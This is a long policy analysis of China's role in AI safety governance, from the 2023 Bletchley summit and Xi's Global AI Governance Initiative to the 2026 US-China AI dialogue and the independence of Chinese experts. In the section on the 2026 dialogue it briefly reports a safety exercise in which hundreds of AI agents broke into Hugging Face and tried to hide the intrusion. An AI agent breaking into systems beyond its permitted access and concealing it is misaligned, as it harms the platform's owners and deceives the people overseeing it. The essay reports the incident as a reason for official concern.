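*China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), an article in the state-run Global Times, told English-language readers that, according to the Declaration, AI poses catastrophic risk to humanity. This is stronger than the Declaration's text, which refers only to a potential for harm. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, told the newspaper that people would one day look back on the Declaration as the origin of AI governance.

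Other passages were closer to what China had long asked for. The word "inclusive" appears six times. The governments agreed to work through "existing international fora", welcomed policies that would help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and promised to bridge the digital divide. Wu had asked for much the same in his speech. Chinese diplomats did not necessarily write these passages, since Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also took part and had their own reasons to want them. The text mentions the United Nations only in connection with its development goals, and does not give it a leading role in governing AI, as China had wanted.

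The Declaration contains few enforceable commitments. The governments "affirm", "recognise" and "encourage". They resolved to support a research network on frontier AI safety, to keep talking, and to build risk-based policies in their own countries. They added twice that countries may classify risks or choose policies according to their "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could therefore keep its existing rules, which emphasise forbidden content, and still say it was following the text.

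The Bletchley Declaration does not require China to register frontier models, test them before release, tell other governments about accidents or spend a set amount on research. It states that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about their plans. It also mentions human rights and fundamental freedoms, but sets no specific duties to protect them.

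The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions stricter suggestions that governments should presume some models dangerous until developers prove them safe, and should test models during training. Both resemble proposals from Ditchley. The government did not record who made the suggestions, and the participants agreed only to return to them at later summits.

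### Was Wu at the ministerial meeting?

On 2 November Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world". Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

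The next day MOST said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November. The Japan Times (2023) carried the Reuters story, and Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* is a longer version. When Reuters asked why Wu had not featured in the public events, the ministry told it to contact the British. A British spokesperson declined to comment on the participation of individual countries.

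Reuters collected several possible explanations. Dowden had told Bloomberg on the first day that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain may have wanted to present a united front around an agreement that China did not support. Protocol may also have mattered, because a vice minister was junior to the others in the room, who included the US vice president and the president of the European Commission.

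The British and Chinese accounts may both be accurate if there was more than one meeting. Besides the leaders' session, the chair's summary mentions that "Digital Ministers" committed to a joint scientific report, which all the countries attending welcomed. Wu could have met with those ministers while Sunak met the smaller group, which would also fit Wu's rank. However, Reuters took the meeting described by MOST to be Sunak's, and neither government has clarified whether they were the same meeting.

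Each government had a reason to describe the day as it did. Sunak's critics at home had objected to letting China into sensitive discussions, and a photograph with Wu would have helped them. China Daily had complained in September about a delegation left to wait on the sidelines, so MOST would not have wanted to confirm it. In the Global Times article of 2 November, Qin An of the China Society of Police Law accused the like-minded countries of following the United States in forming a "small circle" against China.

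### The agreements without China

China did not join the plan from the leaders' session for testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union, and ten companies or their divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent had attended the summit.

Under the plan, governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models made in their countries, before and after release. The tests were to cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments would work on common methods, consider exchanging staff, and share results with countries where a model was to be used, as far as security allowed. They would collaborate with other governments that had "aligned interests". Like the Declaration, the plan was not legally binding,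 but it was far more specific about what officials and companies would do.

MOST declined to tell Reuters why China did not agree to the plan, and it is unclear whether anyone asked it to. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described the plan as an agreement between "like-minded governments and AI companies", which suggests that Britain never offered it to China. Most other signatories of the Declaration did not join the plan either, including India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Testing can reveal exactly how a model could help someone attack a power grid, and attackers could use that information, so Britain would have had reason to keep the group small even without a quarrel with Beijing.

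Britain and the United States also announced national institutes to run such tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley among the steps that led to China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

The division continued at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which followed up on the testing plan. According to the UK government, 27 countries and the European Union backed a broader ministerial statement on severe risks, but China did not. Brazil and Ireland, which had also joined the Bletchley Declaration, were missing from that statement's list too, so a country's absence does not prove that it rejected the text.

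Tse spoke in Seoul at a session attended by ministers, and Concordia AI published his remarks. He wanted an international network to test for early signs of danger in all the main centres of frontier AI development, which would have to include China. If a test found that a system had passed a danger threshold, governments would follow a plan agreed in advance, which might require more safety research or closer human supervision. He told the ministers that at least one major Chinese think tank with government ties and two state-funded laboratories already tested for cybersecurity threats and for ways around a model's safeguards. The testing agreement signed at the same summit had no Chinese member.

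### The scientific report

China was included in the other main decision of 2 November, which was to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Sunak said the model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists review published research for governments. Bengio agreed to chair the first edition, and Sunak said every country had promised to nominate experts.

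UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement from the week after the summit, says that a group of AI academics would help Bengio produce the report and that a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them. So Chinese experts could join the panel as their government's nominees or, like other academics, help write the report.

Cooperating on the report was much easier than cooperating on the testing plan. The report would mostly review existing research, so China would learn few secrets from taking part and would not have to reveal any. Governments could also support the report without promising to act on it. Before the summit, Chatham House had expected Britain to invite China into a new global AI research body, which would have been a larger step.

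As chair, Bengio was also easy for Chinese scientists to work with, because he had just collaborated with several of them at Ditchley and on the paper *Managing AI Risks*.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim edition of the report that China and the other governments at Bletchley had agreed to support, was ready for the Seoul summit. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. In Seoul, Tse quoted its conclusion that the future of general-purpose AI was "remarkably uncertain". He also criticised its section on the misuse of science for covering only biology, and wanted it to include chemistry and other dangerous fields.

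The series is now called the *International AI Safety Report*, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the contributors to its 2026 edition.

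## Why China took part: expert influence and state interests

China went to Bletchley two weeks after Washington tightened its chip restrictions, and while British politicians were demanding that Sunak withdraw the invitation. There are three main explanations. Chinese scientists may have convinced officials that the dangers were real, officials may have feared that other countries would write the rules for AI without China, or China may have attended simply because Britain invited it. All three may be partly true, but different evidence would support each.

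If scientists had persuaded officials, their concern about AI safety should also show up in party documents and domestic rules, which are not written to please foreigners. Officials should also have acted on it, for example by funding safety research or placing new duties on Chinese companies. If Beijing mainly feared exclusion, it would accept texts that committed it to little, promote a text of its own and complain about meetings it could not enter. If China took part mainly because it was invited, its attendance should depend on what each host wanted.

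Sheehan considers China's attendance and its agreement to the Declaration significant, but "not definitive evidence" that the top leaders put real emphasis on AI safety. The Declaration placed no new requirements on China, and Chinese officials had repeatedly expressed concern about being excluded from international governance. Signing allowed them to stay involved whether or not they shared the concerns in the text.

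The events of that autumn mostly fit this reading. China Daily had complained in September about a delegation left on the sidelines, and at the summit Wu Zhaohui asked for a mechanism open to every country. But a government that was afraid of AI would also have wanted to take part, so neither fact is evidence against persuasion. China's domestic policy is stronger evidence against it, because in late 2023 the state was not making any major investment in safety research or using its regulatory tools against frontier risks.

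### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting on China's overseas infrastructure programme that drew mostly developing countries. Britain had confirmed China's invitation to the AI Safety Summit a month earlier, so Beijing had its own statement ready before the summit.

The Initiative has eleven short proposals, many of them about relations between states. China wanted all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, technological monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, the last clearly a reference to the American chip restrictions. It also said that companies selling AI abroad should obey the laws of the buyer's country, and that nobody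 should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs.

Other proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethics, misuse by terrorists and restraint in military use. China also wanted governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk, and developers to make them easier to explain and predict. It wanted developing countries to have a larger voice, and it supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

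A government worried about exclusion would probably write something much like China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative also allowed Wu to present a Chinese programme at Bletchley as well as respond to a British one. China preferred to work through the United Nations but evidently did not insist on it, since it joined a declaration outside the UN two weeks after announcing the initiative. Fear of exclusion explains this well, because a country that prefers one venue but cannot be sure where the rules will be made has reason to attend both.

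The scientists' joint texts also came too late to influence the Initiative. The Ditchley meeting opened on the day of Xi's announcement, and *Managing AI Risks* came out the following week. If Chinese scientists influenced the Initiative, they must have done so earlier, through their work for ministries or the public warnings of the spring and summer.

### How the words "human control" reached Xi's text

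Under one clause of the Initiative, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese wording is identical to a clause in the Ethical Norms that MOST's expert committee published in 2021. The same passage calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, terms the committee had used in its 2019 Principles. Wu then repeated the call for human control at Bletchley.

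Sheehan sees the repetition as a rise in the sentence's official standing. In 2021 it was soft law from one ministry, and by 2023 the top party leadership had endorsed it as a principle. Whoever drafted the Initiative very likely worked from MOST's documents or from something based on them.

Even so, shared wording is weak evidence that the committee had persuaded anyone. Officials like to reuse approved phrases because they are safe, and a drafter can copy a sentence without having met the people who wrote it or knowing their reasons. The idea was also common by then at UNESCO and elsewhere.

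The officials who approved the Initiative may also have understood the words differently than the committee did. Sheehan offers no testimony from people who worked on the Initiative, though he did for the rules protecting delivery riders.

When Colville asked what party leaders understood about AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know". He said one can look at whom they listen to, and gave Andrew Yao as an example. He said he would not be surprised if Yao had briefed people at the level of the Politburo, but he had not seen Yao's name linked to its study sessions. That Yao's warnings reach the leadership is therefore an inference.

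The wording supports a more modest claim, that MOST's academic advisers made it easier for China to take a position on loss of control, whether or not they helped convince its leaders. When the leadership needed a position in 2023, the advisers had already written one and officials had approved it.

### What Britain's invitation explains

Britain also feared being left out. RUSI's *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from a London defence think tank written before the summit, notes that Sunak's government announced the event in June 2023. The European Union and the United States were then arranging a code of conduct for AI in a council to which Britain did not belong. A summit was one way for Britain to show that it was involved too. Inviting China would also have set the summit apart from a meeting of close allies.

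Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, makes the strongest case that the invitation mattered. He calls it politically challenging but correct, and thinks Britain was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. He adds that Chinese leaders have since repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in international AI governance.

China could not have attended without an invitation, and this explanation also fits its absence from the testing plan, which Britain apparently never offered it. But Beijing could have declined the invitation in protest at the chip restrictions, or sent a junior diplomat. Explaining why it sent a vice minister and agreed to the text also requires a Chinese motive.

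The experts' foreign ties may have mattered more in London than in Beijing. British researchers and diplomats already knew Zeng Yi, for instance, which could have made it easier for officials to believe that Chinese guests would have something to say about frontier risk. But the reason ministers gave in public was that China was one of the leading AI powers, which was true whether or not Chinese scientists had ever mentioned extinction.

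### Who had ties abroad

The table compares seven of the people who had written or negotiated about AI with the official who represented China at Bletchley.

| Person | Foreign ties before 2023 | Position in China | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Thirty years at American universities | Dean at Tsinghua | Co-convened Ditchley |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Corporate vice president of Microsoft | Dean at Tsinghua, former president of Baidu | Co-convened Ditchley |
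| Zhang Hongjiang | Helped build Microsoft's Beijing laboratory | BAAI | Signed at Ditchley |
| Zeng Yi | UNESCO, WHO, Cambridge | CAS professor, member of MOST's committee | Signed at Ditchley, chaired a Bletchley roundtable |
| Xue Lan | Forums with UN agencies | Tsinghua professor, chair of MOST's committee | Co-wrote *Managing AI Risks* |
| Fu Ying | Ambassador to Britain, talks with Brookings | Head of CISS, former vice foreign minister | No known part in either meeting |
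| Brian Tse | GovAI, OpenAI, Partnership on AI | Founder of Concordia AI | Attended Bletchley |
| Wu Zhaohui | No known ties to AI safety groups | Vice minister at MOST | Represented China at Bletchley |

All four Chinese signatories at Ditchley had worked for years with foreign universities, companies or international bodies. This is good evidence that such ties explain who went. That is unsurprising, since the organisers needed people they could reach who were comfortable discussing the subject in English. But ties alone did not make someone worry about AI or get them to a meeting. Fu, for example, has no known role in either event.

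Wu came to Bletchley because of his office. A science ministry was also the obvious counterpart for the host, because Britain's new science and technology department was organising the summit with the prime minister's office and the foreign ministry. So the choice of MOST may have had nothing to do with its expert committee.

There is no sign that the Chinese delegation included any of the scientists, even Xue, the ministry's own adviser. This is weak evidence against the idea that they persuaded Beijing to attend, since Beijing might then have been expected to bring some of them. The evidence is weak because the Chinese government has not published a full list of delegates.

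### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

The Third Plenum is a meeting of the party's Central Committee, held about every five years, that sets the direction of economic and social policy. Its July 2024 decision is a better test of the leaders' concern than Bletchley because they wrote it mainly for Chinese officials. In the party's own English translation, they called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests a more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

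The leaders did not say which dangers they meant, so analysts have looked for clues in the surrounding text. The clause is in a section on national security, under the heading of "public security governance". It follows items on disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity. The leaders dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that *anquan* here meant protection from large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics, rather than censorship.

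The official commentaries are less clear. The explainer published with the decision mentions the risks of AI to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". The State Council had listed almost the same risks in its 2017 plan, which suggests that the explainer drew on that older text. An article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, went further and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on how to keep general-purpose models controllable. According to Singer and colleagues, however, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote the article, so it may not represent the central leadership's view.

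Singer's reading is more confident than Sheehan's. He relies partly on a study guide to the decision, edited by Xi and three top advisers, which tells readers to take AI safety seriously and links it to national security. But Sheehan thought leaders also had national security in mind when they used *anquan* in the older sense, so the link does not show a new concern with loss of control. Singer offers better evidence when he writes that, by October 2024, Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both explicitly called for measures to prevent loss of human control.

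In April 2025 the Politburo held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Together, these texts make it likely that some leaders had begun to take large-scale AI risks seriously by 2024 or 2025, but they do not show what those leaders believed when Wu flew to London in 2023.

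Singer and colleagues suggest that Chinese experts gained some of their influence because China took part in the talks. In their account, the presence of prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley and among the signatories of the extinction statement gave AI safety legitimacy in China as a possible policy priority. Scientists who already worried about AI safety could then point to what foreign governments were doing.

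They also found that China still strongly wanted to take part in talks abroad. They thought this was probably the government's main reason for backing CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. When they examined the association in mid-2025, its website was only in English, and it had no apparent staff or budget of its own. If the government had been mainly concerned about dangerous Chinese models, it would have started by paying people to test them.

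### The US-China dialogue of 2026

Bilateral talks offer a different test of why China takes part, because neither government gains admission to a group by joining them. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired this first round.

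Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described them as a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. It said only that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). During the visit, the governments also reached an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

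According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Ditchley scientists had gone further three years earlier, asking for such tests to be required by law.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader remark by Xi from Xinhua. He told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had now used the committee's 2021 phrase in a meeting with Trump, but it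 was still unclear which kind of control he meant.

Some suspect that China offers such talks in exchange for chips. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks Washington should walk away if chips are all Chinese officials want, because a half-hearted concession would not make any model safer. He expects dialogue itself to reveal a lot, because officials who have worked on a risk talk about it differently from those who have only been told to call it serious.

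The evidence is mixed. Trade officials lead the talks, and on 12 November China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. But Xi still met Trump three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again on 16 November, and spoke about human control. As in October 2023, China objected to the restrictions but did not make its participation depend on them.

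By 2026 officials also had reasons for concern that did not come from professors. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in. Any government could see that such an attack might cross a border. The dialogue is therefore better evidence of what Beijing feared after these incidents than of why it had gone to Bletchley.

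Sheehan expects each country to make AI safer only when it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. On this view, concern about AI's dangers is harder to separate from self-interest. If a Chinese leader came to see an escaped AI system as a threat to China and acted on that belief, he would be acting from state interest, but the scientists who had warned him could also rightly claim some influence.

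The incident channel may eventually show China accepting burdens for the sake of safety, as we would expect if experts had persuaded its leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. Beijing could build on its existing rules, which require companies to register and test many models. The two sides set the next round of talks for 27 November 2026. Three days before, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

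## How independent the Chinese experts are

All four Chinese scientists who signed the Ditchley statement worked for institutions that the state runs or helped to set up. That alone does not show whether they could have refused to sign or said something their government disliked. Outsiders rarely see what officials tell scientists in private, but they can check a scientist's employer, official posts and publications, whether he needs permission to travel, and whether he has ever contradicted government policy in public.

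### Employers, money and official posts

Xue Lan has the most formal advisory role. He chairs the expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology and is a counsellor of the State Council, but he works for Tsinghua, so he could lose both posts and still be a professor. But Tsinghua is a state university, so a serious quarrel with the government would probably affect his position there too.

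Andrew Yao is not a known member of that committee. His influence comes from his reputation, and officials would find it embarrassing to silence China's only Turing Award winner after Xi Jinping publicly praised him. But he also has a lot to protect, because he needs Tsinghua's support for both his older institute and the university's new College of AI, which Singer and colleagues say he now also leads.

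The head of a state-backed laboratory is probably in a weaker position than either professor. Training large models is expensive, and BAAI owes its existence to the city government and MOST. A director who angered them would endanger his colleagues' work as well as his own. Concordia AI says it takes no government money, but it would have little to offer foreigners if Chinese officials and companies stopped talking to it.

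Party membership is a less useful test of independence. Universities do not usually publicize which of their scientists are members, and the party has about 100 million members, so membership is weak evidence of a person's views on AI. A party office would matter more, because its holder has to carry out party decisions.

### The law on foreign NGOs

Since 1 January 2017, a Chinese law has governed what non-profit organisations from outside the mainland may do there. It covers foundations, charities and think tanks, including those from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. An organisation that wants an office must first find a Chinese state body willing to supervise it, then register with the police. Without an office, it can run an activity for up to a year through a Chinese partner, which must file the plan with the police.

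The law also bars a foreign non-profit that has done neither of these things from paying a person or organisation in mainland China to carry out activities for it. The police can inspect offices and look into bank accounts. The law forbids political activities and anything that endangers national security, but does not define them precisely, so a cautious organisation will avoid anything that might count as either.

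Foreign universities are partly exempt, as are research institutes in science and engineering. Their exchanges with Chinese counterparts come under other rules, so Berkeley can work with Tsinghua more easily than an American AI safety charity can open an office in Beijing or fund a Chinese group. This may be one reason so much of the contact before 2023 went through universities.

China's law on foreign NGOs does not govern Concordia directly, because Concordia is a Chinese organisation, but the law limits who abroad can support it. Under a similar system, Chinese non-profits register with the civil affairs authorities, and most also need a state body to supervise them. A company needs no such supervisor, and the law on foreign NGOs does not cover fees from corporate clients. These rules would give a group like Concordia a good reason to call itself a social enterprise and fund itself partly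 through consulting, though Concordia has not publicly given this reason.

### Permission to leave the country

The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a May 2026 Bloomberg report that the Chinese authorities had begun to require some AI specialists at private companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Officials were choosing people by their perceived importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* describes a milder step in March 2025, when Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States.

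By September 2026 the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). All these reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

The evidence is stronger for exit rules that took effect on 15 September, because China announced them. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the rules allow exit bans on people deemed to endanger the country's industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which quotes the state-run China Daily, ties the bans to suspected violations of export controls or rules on trade in technology. Scientists who only talk about AI safety should not be covered,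 but those who share unpublished test results with a foreign laboratory might worry that they are.

According to Bloomberg, Beijing has for years restricted travel by "prominent college researchers", as well as by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. The professors Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi may therefore have needed approval to travel long before 2026, though none of them is known to have said so.

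Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin attended the scientists' dialogue in London in April 2026 despite the restrictions. Tsinghua AIR calls Zhang a foreign academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for members who are not Chinese citizens, so he may have more freedom to travel than his colleagues. It is too early to know whether the September rules have stopped any of these scientists from travelling abroad.

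Officials seem to want to stop technology and talent from leaving China, and there is no evidence that they want to stop warnings about AI. But scientists who need permission for every trip have a reason not to annoy the officials who grant it. The travel restrictions also make it hard to broaden the dialogues, since the engineers who know most about China's best models now need permission too.

### Are the warnings sincere?

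Sceptics claim that Chinese warnings about AI are meant to improve China's image abroad, and also that the experts merely repeat an official line.

In 2023, when Britain was considering whether to invite China to its summit, Air Street Press, the publication of a technology investment firm, argued that Chinese AI rules serve political control more than safety. It said the authorities' use of AI to repress the Uighurs in Xinjiang shows that the state does not intend to follow the rules it sets for companies. It also accused China of making company delegates at the UN's telecommunications agency take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted the way it wanted. If that is true, delegates from Chinese companies may have no more freedom than diplomats.

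Most of this is about the government, so someone can accept all of it and still think that Zeng or Yao is sincere. But it is a good reason not to treat an expert's sincerity as a sign that his government is sincere.

In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Elmgren answers the claim about image by pointing out that the experts were mostly speaking to Chinese audiences. If their statements were meant to deceive foreigners, he writes, the deception was extremely incompetent. He also cites the American analyst Thomas Mahnken, who told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risk in China. The statements could hardly have fooled foreigners who, like Mahnken, did not know about them.

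His argument is weaker against the other claim, since officials also want Chinese audiences to hear the official line. Elmgren accepts that a prominent person may sometimes pass on a message under instruction, whether or not he agrees with it. To tell when experts are giving their own views, he proposes looking at subjects on which the leadership has not yet settled on a view. Experts generally do not contradict party guidelines, but they have considerable room on these subjects, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

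By this rule, the date of a warning matters a great deal. When Huang Tiejun wrote about a superbrain in 2015, and when he and Gao Wen co-authored a paper on AGI in 2021, the party had no position on machines escaping control. It had one by July 2026, when Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in a speech that MIRI quotes. A professor who gives the same warning today may well believe it, but he is also agreeing with the president.

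Later statements are still informative when they go further than the official position. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. On a 2026 panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. He did not criticise any policy, but if he is right, nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence meet Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control.

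Other statements are hard to distinguish from the government's. In April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua said that China had consistently placed equal emphasis on development and security in AI governance. "Equal emphasis" is an official phrase that also appears in the 2023 rules on generative AI.

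The same formula can give cover for criticism. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab has often pointed out that work on safety lags behind work on capabilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which the two should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. Elmgren notes that METR, an American group that tests AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before, and thinks it may have influenced Zhou. Even so, his proposal is very close to the party's own language, and officials could not easily object to it.

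### What the experts have signed and what they leave out

The pause letter of March 2023 looks like a good test of independence, because its signatories wanted to stop something that governments and companies were eager to do. Zeng signed it, and Elmgren writes that Huang did too. In 2025 Huang, still BAAI's chairman, claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which Elmgren finds implausible. Huang evidently felt no need to distance himself from the letter.

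However, signing did not require either man to oppose Chinese interests. The letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no Chinese laboratory was known to have one. A six-month pause would mainly have stopped American companies and given Chinese ones time to catch up. Chinese officials therefore had little reason to object to the signatures, which may still have been sincere.

The call to spend a third of research money on safety was less convenient for the Chinese government, which was making no major investment in safety research. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the other Ditchley signatories addressed the call to governments as well as leading developers. But they named no country, and China had no policy on the right share for them to contradict. Elmgren's rule predicts that experts have the most freedom in such cases. It would be stronger evidence of independence if one of them publicly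 criticised a particular Chinese programme for spending too little on safety.

State surveillance is probably the subject the Chinese experts are least free to discuss. The red lines that the scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024 do not include it. In 2020, Xue complained about companies collecting personal data, but not about the police doing so. Zeng helped write the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation, whose final version rejects mass surveillance, but that is a collective text and contains no accusation against any country.

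This silence about surveillance is suggestive, but it is limited evidence of how independent the Chinese experts are. The Western signatories in Beijing also left surveillance off the list, since the meeting was about catastrophic risk. No one seems to have systematically searched what the Chinese experts have written in Chinese. An outsider also couldn't tell whether the silence came from fear, caution or lack of interest.

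Military AI is different, because Chinese specialists discuss it openly. Fu Ying's centre, CISS, held a forum in January 2026 at which the militarisation of AI was one of four main topics, according to CGAIG (2026), a research centre at Fudan University. Nearly 30 scholars attended, some from the National Defense University. The Chinese edition of the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues has a chapter on competition and cooperation between China and the United States in military AI.

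The limit seems to depend on who is speaking and how specific they are. Security scholars may discuss how armies in general should use AI, while the computer scientists mostly avoid the subject. Detailed public criticism of China's own weapons programmes is hard to find from either group. Computer scientists may avoid military AI simply because they do not work on weapons, but they would also know that it is more sensitive than superintelligence.

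Concordia AI has some room to ask awkward questions. In September 2026 the organization published an article on whether it is safe for China to release its best AI models openly, a practice Wu Zhaohui had defended at Bletchley. A month later Concordia explained China's new export controls on AI to foreign readers. Neither subject is forbidden, and the leadership was still weighing the benefits and risks of open release.

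### CnAISDA, a network that speaks for China

Several of these experts represent China in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) without clearly working for the Chinese government, which makes the association the closest test of their independence.

China had a practical reason to create such a body. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not among the ten founding members. DigiChina thinks this was at least partly because China had no institute of its own.

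Several groups wanted to become China's national AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe months of rumours in 2024, with would-be national institutes appearing in Beijing and Shanghai. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide with a name close to the one China later adopted. When CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, it combined existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one of the competing groups. The institute that Zeng directs in Beijing was not a member, but he had a place through the CAS Institute of Automation.

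CnAISDA has eight members. Six are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the CAS institute, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Lab and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are think tanks tied to the industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) already tests AI systems. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) is a more surprising member, because it had done little on AI safety and part of its business is testing and developing products for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

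DigiChina found no clear indication that CnAISDA was a government office, but noted that all the network's members were subject to state supervision. CnAISDA claimed government backing at its launch in Paris. A Chinese vice premier was attending the summit there as Xi's special representative, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that no official had publicly endorsed the network.

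An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, has since confirmed the backing, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The article, from late 2025, still found no dedicated staff or budget. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 staff. The article is largely based on the paper by Singer and colleagues, so it is not an independent source.

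The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris contains ideas from both the scientists and the state. It makes the United Nations the central platform for governing AI, as Chinese diplomats always do, and repeats the three adjectives from Xi's 2018 formula in a different order. It also calls for scientific consensus on red lines and refers to AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese text uses *shengcunxing*, the same word for "existential" as the Ditchley statement. The scientists could therefore represent China without giving up their strongest claim, which the Bletchley Declaration had left out.

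As individuals, Yao and Xue had asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety. The document leaves out this demand, their most expensive, and only encourages countries to increase investment, without a figure. A text that eight institutions have to accept will usually be vaguer than one by a group of like-minded scientists, but a spending target would also have exposed how little China spends on safety.

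The English and Chinese texts also differ slightly. The English calls for "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems, whereas the Chinese calls only for early warning. The organisation's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That modestly supports the sceptics, though the Chinese text also contains the passage on existential risk.

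Since then CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025 it organised panels with foreign experts and presented a slightly expanded version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made the previous December. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was missing from the second. In March 2026 the network's experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues. I-AIIG (2026) reports that the visitors presented research on how to verify an international agreement on extreme AI risks.

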